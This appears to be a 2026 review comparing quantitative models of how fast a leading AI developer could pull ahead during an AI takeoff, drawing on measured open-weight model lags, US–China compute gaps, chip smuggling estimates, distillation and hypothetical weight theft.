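A follower that does its own research is much more dangerous to a leader that pauses. A follower that is six months behind, copies nothing and has half the leader's compute catches up in six months rather than twelve. With equal compute, it catches up in 4.4 months.

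Growth in compute also reduces the leader's margin while both sides pause. The capability gap stays fixed, but the longer a follower waits before secretly restarting, the more chips it has. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. In Gan's main example, an agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months.

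The same growth in compute helps a late starter in an open race. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another paper that uses this takeoff model, a lab that starts a year late can follow the same research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still used half, it would finish takeoff in about 11 months rather than 18, cutting the leader's 12-month lead to about five months even if it copied nothing from the leader.

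This result holds only if the late starter has as many chips as the leader on any given date. In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whoever is ahead, so the leader cannot use its success to buy a larger share of it. In Sytsma's model the leader can, which makes its lead harder to erase.

### Labs that choose their own speed

In all these simulations, the modeller decides how hard each side tries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models three identical labs that make this choice themselves. Each wants to win a commercial prize by arriving first, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. In the model, takeoff lasts 18 months when the labs choose for themselves and 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

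Because the labs are identical, the model can show why they hurry but not whether a leader would stay ahead. It does show that a lab can't easily make up lost time just by moving more of its compute into research. Moving one more percentage point brings its arrival forward by only about three days. By the same equations, raising the share from 50% to 95%, with nothing left for customers, would shorten takeoff by only about three and a half months, from 18 months to about 14.6. A lab that did this after starting six months late could still finish slightly ahead of a rival that stayed at 50%, but only because it would also have more compute by then.

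When one lab adopts the slower pace of the common rule, the others slow only part of the way, so a leader that slows down cannot count on its rivals to match it. Gan also cites a 2026 two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace.

In Burtsev's model, sharing helps the whole group reach superintelligence sooner. Gan's labs would instead slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, so part of the incentive to race would remain.

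## How large are the real gaps that the models start from?

To apply any of these models to a real race, a user has to specify how far behind the follower starts, how much compute it has, how much leaks to it, and how much AI speeds up research on each side. By December 2026, researchers had published measurements relevant to all of these, but few compare one leading developer with one follower. Most compare American companies with Chinese ones, or closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download.

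### Three months, or seven, or ten

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The estimate uses an index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis that places models from different years on one scale. Kimi scored 337, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The first publicly available closed model to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which became available 93 days earlier.

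Gan calls this a calendar lag, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It had been 52 days behind on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to it, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon has plenty of chips, so the open-weight lag partly reflects which companies choose to publish their weights. Chinese developers also seem to be keeping more of their best models private, according to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026). If so, the best Chinese model may be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model.

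Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI calculates that open-weight models have been four months behind on average on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

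A model that far behind can still do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even without meaning to, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to general ability. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) similarly puts Chinese models about eight months behind, on the grounds that they do better on benchmarks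 than in everyday use.

### First place in the autumn of 2026

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. On 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Five days later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, nine points above Argon, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026). By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second.

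On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. The four-month open-weight lag corresponds to eight points on the index, so a five-point lead equals roughly two and a half months. Smaller differences may not be real. Bogaart and colleagues give only a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

These rankings also show how much a measured gap depends on who released a model last. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the Intelligence Index before Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap to 3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the gap was back to 11 or 12 points by 4 December. A simulation that started from the 3-point gap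 in October would have put the follower in a far better position than one that started from the gap six weeks later.

### Models the public cannot use

A takeoff model needs the gap between the systems that developers use for their own research, which may be stronger than the ones they sell. If both sides wait before releasing a model, then

internal lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

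Suppose the public lag is three months, the leader tests each model for three months before release, and the follower releases each model after one month. The internal lag is then five months. If the delays were reversed, the internal lag would be one month.

Some evidence suggests that the leaders' delays are longer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for cybersecurity work, while Anthropic's own engineers could use it for everything, according to Second Thoughts. Google also limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users at first. Raschka counts only public models and warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

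The choice of starting date can greatly change the measured gap. DeepSeek's R1 came out only a month after the full version of OpenAI's o1, but Raschka puts it 130 days behind, counting from the preview version that OpenAI released in September 2024.

### An eightfold or tenfold gap in compute

The compute gap is much larger than test scores suggest. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic.

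The gap between the United States and China is similar in size. Bogaart and colleagues report from chip import data that about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one.

Chinese factories can't close this gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes and found that Huawei produces about a 25th as much computing power as Nvidia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect the Chinese site to stay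 far behind until at least 2028.

The compute gap between countries can differ from the gap between developers, however. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than the 1.7 million it attributes to OpenAI alone. A Chinese project that pooled nearly all the country's chips might therefore match OpenAI, whereas MiniMax or Zhipu would have less than a tenth as much. AI 2027 gives its follower half the leader's compute because it assumes that China pools its chips.

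### Smuggled chips and rented ones

About a third of China's compute may have arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends:

| | Chips leaving supply chains | Chips on sale in China |
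|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Indictments and press investigations, covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Press reports on the number of sellers and the size of their deals |
| Biggest unknown | Share of smuggling that anyone detects (median guess 25%) | Chips sold per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 a year |
| Median estimate | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

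Combining the two estimates gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. The estimates are not fully independent, because some of the same chips and press reports appear in both. The guess about detection draws on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Without smuggling, by the median estimate, China would have had about 6% of the world's AI compute instead of 9%, and the American advantage would have been roughly twelvefold instead of eightfold.

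The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allowed at the time. That changed on 19 November 2026. The United States now requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*

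Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If each new model still came out 64 days behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, Moonshot would be about five months behind on average with a release every six months, and about eight months behind with a release every year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

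These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect. Moonshot might keep some of its access through licences or find other suppliers, and another Chinese developer might release a strong model in the meantime.

### Can leakage make up for ten times less compute?

If compute mattered as much as the models assume and nothing leaked from the leaders, a developer with a tenth of their compute should be more than three to seven months behind. Epoch AI considered three ways such a developer could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Each helps it catch up only if it helps the leaders less, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

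Chinese developers also innovate. DeepSeek, for example, came up with a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate words to one another, and a more efficient way to train models by trial and error. A shortage of chips may also push a company to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. But testing ideas takes compute, and most of what AI companies spend on compute goes on experiments. Some inventions also help more at larger scales. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after allowing for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster than the followers.

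Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of research. The leaders can also copy their rivals, which is easy when those rivals publish papers and weights.

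Distillation, or training on another model's output, helps the follower most. When researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on output from R1, the models reached scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much compute on a science benchmark and more than a hundred times as much on a mathematics benchmark. But narrow tests exaggerate the benefit. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat similar models on a range of benchmarks with a sixth of the data, and distillation accounts for only part of that.

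Distillation doesn't take much data, either. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small models capture less of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on the science benchmark, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind, and learning to reason still takes a lot of trial and error. Leading developers can also keep their best models private.

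Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes the gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. A rough calculation suggests that this is about right. Davidson and Houlden put the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, so a developer with a tenth of the chips should be a year behind. If distillation makes up for a factor of three to five of that shortage, the developer would be about four to six months behind, which is close to the measured lags. On a logarithmic scale, 30% to 50% of the gap remains, somewhat more than the quarter that Sytsma assumes would remain after copying.

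By the same arithmetic, stopping distillation could double or triple the lag. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it wants to restrict, claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it also closed the loopholes in its chip controls. The lower end of that range fits the calculation, but even a 12-month lead assumes that copying by other means makes little difference.

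The events of 2026 offer a weak test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. After American companies strengthened their defences against it, more than two months passed without a flagship model from any Chinese developer. In that time, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts see other reasons for their progress too, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ended the lull, refutes the idea that Chinese progress is all distillation. The model does count against the strongest version of that idea, but Moonshot could have used data it collected before the defences went up, so the next generation of Chinese models will be a better test.

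None of this covers stolen weights, which are the most valuable thing that leaks in AI 2027.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

The most detailed public figures on the research speed-up come from Anthropic. Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer added over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August.

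The code figures measure quantity, not the speed of AI progress. METR's central estimate is that progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times the historical rate, far less than 45 times. Some of the extra code may have little value, and engineers now spend much of their time directing and checking Claude instead of writing code themselves. Progress also depends on experiments, which more code does not speed up if the chips are already fully used.

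The 26% figure is closer to the input that the takeoff models use, because it covers research as well as coding. But Anthropic got it by having its own models rate the work, and "led" still means under human supervision. If Claude really had taken over 26% of research tasks, the Full Takeoff Model's formula would give a speed-up of between 1.35 and 2.5, depending on how much AI labour Anthropic could run. The speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimate falls within that range, so the two figures are consistent, but the range is too wide for this to be a strong test.

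A lead depends on the difference between the leader's speed-up and the follower's, and Anthropic's figures cover only its own. Its rivals also get some of the benefit, because Anthropic sells Claude. According to Second Thoughts, engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own coding tools in early 2026, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. The part of the speed-up that rivals don't share comes from models Anthropic hasn't released, so Anthropic's advantage could be much smaller than its total speed-up.

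### Is automated research widening any lead yet?

No measurement so far shows a lead growing because of automated research. Fable 5.2's record score was above the earlier trend, which is what faster research would produce, but Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point". The score also can't show whether AI, more chips or an ordinary good idea was responsible.

The lag of open-weight models has not clearly grown either. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months and seven index points, and now puts it at four months and eight points since January 2026, a small change for measurements this rough. On Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, shows the lag peaking at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then falling to 2 to 3.5 months. Google's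 comeback, which Tadepalli cites as evidence against an early lock-in, also suggests that trailing developers can catch up.

Lasting leads have simpler explanations than AI speeding up AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead for several years before AI could do much research, and Second Thoughts attributes this to success attracting money, customers and talented staff. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, but Chinese executives mostly blame a shortage of chips.

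It may be too early to see an effect. If a leader progressed at 1.7 times the ordinary pace for three months while a follower kept to the ordinary pace, the leader would gain about two extra months of ordinary progress. The published lags differ by more than that between benchmarks, and a single release can shrink the Intelligence Index gap from 12 points to 3.

The effect should become easier to see as AI does more of the research, because a shortage of chips would then also mean a shortage of researchers. Parrack makes this argument about the American advantage. Under the rules in AI 2027's takeoff supplement, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would move at 40% of the leader's speed if the shortage limited only its experiments, but at about 19% if AI also did all the research. Epoch AI also expects that companies able to run more of the best AI could pull ahead even if the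 compute gap stayed the same, though in April it described the gains so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

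## Which assumptions make the models disagree?

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up about nine months behind in one model and several years behind in another. Much of this disagreement comes from what each model leaves out. The table compares six models, including Davidson and Houlden's software explosion model and Sytsma's two-bloc model.

| | Full Takeoff Model | Software explosion model | AI 2027 takeoff forecast | AI Futures Model | Two-bloc model | Gan's model |
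|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is represented | World economy with one frontier | One developer | Leading company | Leading company | Two blocs | Leader and follower |
| What drives progress | Investment and automation | AI research labour | Human research time, shortened by AI | Research taste, coding and compute | Technology, deployment and hardware | Own research and copying |
| Does compute differ between developers? | No | No | No, but a separate forecast gives shares | No | Yes | It can |
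| Leakage | All software research is shared | None | None | None | Part of one parameter | A fixed share of the gap each month |
| Where growth stops | Results end at full automation | Limits of software | No ceiling | Limits of intelligence | No ceiling | Top of a fixed scale |
| Main output | Years from 20% to 100% automation | Years of progress made in one year | Dates of milestones | Dates of milestones | Share of runs with a 100-fold income gap | Whether and when the follower catches up |
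| Most influential input | Compute needed to train AGI | Returns to software research | Time humans alone would need | How fast research taste improves | Whether a technology gap feeds itself | Starting lag and catch-up time |

Davidson ranked the inputs of the Full Takeoff Model. Most of the other entries in the last row are inferences from how much each model's results change when an input changes.

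### Have the modellers compared them?

A few modellers have compared their results with earlier ones. In what they call a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance of a software explosion faster than the median case in AI 2027's takeoff forecast. The two models start from different points. Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with AI that has taken over all research, but they think this AI is closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its superhuman AI researcher.

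The AI Futures Project compared its newer model with the one it published alongside AI 2027. The newer model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the older model's median, and it puts the arrival of the superhuman coder about five years later. Roughly one of those years comes from new estimates of the trend in AI abilities, and another from slower expected growth in chips and staff. The other three come from changes to how the model represents experiments and AI's help with research, so the choice of equations mattered more than the new data.

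These comparisons cover only how fast the leader moves. No published comparison seems to put the same follower into several models. The results below are inferences from each model's equations at median or default values, except those identified as published by a modeller.

### A follower with a tenth of the compute

| Model | Effect on the follower |
|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Nine months behind, if takeoff lasts three years |
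| Software explosion model | 25% of the leader's speed from any given level |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | 19% of the leader's speed |
| AI Futures Model | 13% to 18% of the leader's speed |
| Two-bloc model | After 20 years, the leader is 4 times as rich instead of 1.4 times |
| Gan's model | Progress is 13% slower at first |

The Full Takeoff Model assumes that all developers share the same software, so a follower trails only because it has fewer chips. The leader takes three years to cross a 10,000-fold gap, or nine months for each factor of ten, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is nine months behind.

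In the next three models, a shortage of chips slows research itself, because the chips run both the experiments and the AI researchers. At 25% of the leader's speed, the follower needs four years to make the progress the leader made in its first year.

In Sytsma's equations, hardware does not directly affect technology. A follower with few chips runs less AI and so learns less from using it, but its research does not otherwise slow down. The table's figures are for the "stable gap" example, in which the leader starts 28% ahead in technology and deployment. The follower starts with a tenth of the leader's hardware in one case and 28% behind in hardware in the other.

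Losing nine tenths of its compute hardly affects Gan's follower, because copying supplies 81% of its progress at first and needs no chips in that model. The loss slows the follower's own research by about two thirds, but that research was a small part of its total progress.

Chinese developers have recently been only a few months behind the leading developers despite having roughly a tenth of the compute. This fits the Full Takeoff Model and Gan's model better than the others. But AI was doing only part of the research in that period, and the three models with the largest slowdowns describe a later stage.

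### A single theft

If a follower with half the leader's compute steals the leader's AI once, the two are brought level. In the software explosion model, the leader then regains a three-month lead after about six months. This takes about five months in AI 2027's forecast and between three and a half and seven months in the AI Futures Model. If the follower has only a tenth of the leader's compute, it takes between two and six weeks in all three.

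The models agree fairly well about theft because it removes the gap but not the chip shortage that caused it. They probably overstate how much the thief gains. The software explosion model, for example, uses one number for all software, so a thief in it who steals an AI model also gets the knowledge needed to train the next one.

In the Full Takeoff Model, the follower already has the leader's algorithms, so it gains only a training run. With half the compute, it could train an equally good model itself within three months. In Gan's model, the follower starts to fall behind again immediately because it has nothing left to copy and its own research is slow.

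Sytsma reports that in the two-bloc model, the size of a gap does not determine whether it grows. In the "development flywheel" example, a theft that erased the technology gap in year five would delay the 100-fold income gap from about year 13 to year 16. The leader would still have more hardware and wider deployment, so it would pull ahead in technology again.

The published account of a theft of model weights is the AI 2027 scenario. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that announced the scenario, says China maintains "near-parity" after stealing the weights. That term fairly describes the two-month time lead, but not the gap in capability.

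### Ideas that leak every month

In the Full Takeoff Model, all software research reaches every developer immediately, while in the software explosion model, AI 2027's forecast and the AI Futures Model, none of it leaks. A user who compares a trailing developer's progress across these models is therefore comparing two extreme assumptions about leakage, perhaps without realising it.

In the median run of the software explosion model, a moderate leak more than halves the widest gap between the leader and a follower that has equal compute and is three months behind. If the follower closes a tenth of the remaining gap in software doublings each month, the widest gap is worth about seven months of progress at the earlier pace, instead of 16.

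Most of this benefit comes early. The leaked ideas bring the follower's software to the level needed for automated research about six weeks sooner, so the leader has less time at its fastest pace before the follower also automates research. AI 2027's forecast and the AI Futures Model should respond similarly, since automation speeds up progress in both.

Gan's published leakage rate is similar, but it applies to a different measure of capability. The two-bloc model includes leakage in λ₁, the effect of a technology gap on the gap's own growth. If only an eighth of the leader's software advantage survived copying, instead of the quarter that Sytsma assumes, the upper limit for λ₁ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.26, and the share of runs with an intelligence explosion would fall from five eighths to a little under half.

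### A later start for the follower

In the software explosion model, the widest gap between leader and follower nearly doubles, from 1.3 to 2.5 years of progress, if the follower automates its research six months after the leader instead of three. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's published medians, the superhuman AI researcher arrives four months after the superhuman coder. If the follower got its superhuman coder six months after the leader did, the leader would already have automated all of its research two months earlier.

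The published runs of the two-bloc model already vary the length of the head start, which affects how large the gap becomes but not how often it closes.

In Gan's published results, a late starter can move through takeoff faster because it has more chips. The AI Futures Model seems to imply that a later start makes takeoff slower. At one setting, going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes 2.7 years, but more than four if the Automated Coder arrives in 2040.

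These results are compatible. Gan delays one lab while compute keeps doubling every six months. In the AI Futures Model, the later date applies to everyone, and by 2040 the supply of chips is growing more slowly. In that model, a follower only a few months late would still benefit from having more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

A user of the Full Takeoff Model can delay the start of automation only by assuming fewer chips or worse software.

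### A ceiling on software

Davidson and Houlden's published model includes a ceiling on how far software can improve. If a follower faces the same ceiling, the leader gets close to it first and slows down while the follower is still improving quickly, so the gap in capability shrinks even if nothing leaks to the follower.

The table shows their median run for two followers that automate research three months after the leader. The gap is in months of progress at the earlier pace. The time lead is how long after a given date the follower reaches the level the leader had on that date.

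| Months after the leader automates research | Gap, equal compute | Time lead, equal compute | Gap, half the compute | Time lead, half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 3 | 21 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 | 3 | 24 | 9 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| 48 | 0.7 | 3 | 6 | 28 |

When compute is equal, the capability gap on any date is the progress the leader made in the previous three months. At month six, the leader has just made 16 months of ordinary progress in three months, so a small lead in time can be a large lead in capability. Four years in, the leader makes less than a month of ordinary progress in three months, so the same three-month delay makes little difference to capability.

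The follower with half the compute also narrows the capability gap, but its time lag keeps growing. By month 48 it is only six months of progress behind, yet it needs another 28 months to reach the leader's current level because improvements near the limit are hard to find. Whether the follower seems to be recovering or losing badly therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in capability or in time.

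The gap also depends on how progress slows as software approaches its limits. If returns stayed high until software was very close to those limits, the gap would peak higher, then close faster because the leader's progress would stop more suddenly.

A low ceiling on algorithmic improvement also limits how large the gap can get. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold improvement equals about a year of AI progress at the recent pace, so a follower could hardly fall more than about a year of progress behind during the explosion.

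The AI Futures Model also has a ceiling, so it should show the same narrowing of the gap. AI 2027's forecast has no ceiling and stops at superintelligence, and the Full Takeoff Model's main results stop at full automation, before a ceiling would have much effect. In Gan's model, the leader reaches the top of the scale after 18 months, and the follower reaches it at least ten months later.

The two-bloc model has no ceiling on technology, so a self-reinforcing technology gap can keep growing for the full 20 years. The nearest thing to a ceiling is an example Sytsma calls the "scaling wall", in which each gap shrinks by about a quarter a year on its own and the links between gaps are weak. Sytsma reports rapid convergence in this case. If a six-month head start makes the leader 65% richer, that advantage would shrink to about 19% after five years and 6% after ten.

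Developers that reach the same ceiling would still be unequal if one had more chips. Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 the leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its compute. A follower with the same software and a tenth of the chips could run only about 100,000.

### Shared sources and guesses

The models rely on some of the same research, so agreement between them is not strong evidence. Davidson and Houlden extend a 2025 analysis by Eth and Davidson, and Sytsma uses the same analysis to set the upper limit for λ₁. Both papers on the software explosion draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. If those estimates are too high, the software explosion model and the two-bloc model could both overestimate the lead.

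Other inputs have also passed from one model to another. Davidson and Houlden assume the same number and speed of AI researchers as Kokotajlo and Lifland do in defining a superhuman AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden also use AI 2027's survey about working with a tenth of the compute as evidence for the initial speed-up. They report the answer as progress 40% slower, or 60% of the original speed, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland use 40% of the original speed. The AI Futures Model builds on the Full Takeoff Model, and Gan's starting values come from an example by the AI Futures Project.

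Where the models don't share a source, they often depend on guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They also included forecasts by four people from the company FutureSearch, whose combined median for the first step of takeoff was 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper worried that its formal presentation would make people think evidence supported the estimates.

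Historical data can help set some inputs. Lifland told AXRP that the AI Futures Model starts its simulation in the 2010s and uses later years to set how quickly ideas get harder to find. But this checks only the frontier's path. None of the six modellers fitted a follower's path to historical data, so what the models imply about catching up is untested against the past ten years of AI progress.

### Developers that never react

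In all six models, the modeller decides in advance how developers behave. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system, make it safe or assess legal risks. Sytsma tests policies that a follower could use, but assumes that the leader does not respond to them and that the blocs cannot form alliances or trade AI products. Sytsma notes that if the leader exported AI products, both blocs might benefit and the follower might have less reason to develop its own.

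Real developers would probably behave differently depending on the size of the lead. Lifland told AXRP that in a close race, companies would probably release their best models sooner. They would also feel more pressure to hurry, because they would not trust one another. A government could decide the race by backing one company, even if the companies' AI systems were almost equally good.

Withholding a model also reduces leakage, because a follower cannot train on a private model's output. If a leader kept its models private for longer as it pulled further ahead, less would leak and the lead could grow faster. Changing one assumption at a time misses this effect. The AI Futures Project's original timelines forecast covers only what the leading company develops internally, so it doesn't help predict when rivals could start learning from a new model.

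Modelling a decision to slow down would require modelling what safety work achieves. Lifland said he had made a very simple model of this for the project's next scenario. In it, the chance that an AI is aligned depends on how well the developer's leaders make decisions and on how much compute goes to alignment, compared with how much the developer would use for capabilities at full speed. He thought the hard part was estimating the chance of alignment in the first place, and that a more detailed simulation would not solve this.

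None of the six models includes mergers, which could suddenly change how developers rank. Under Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, any two of Google, xAI and Anthropic would together have more compute than the leader.
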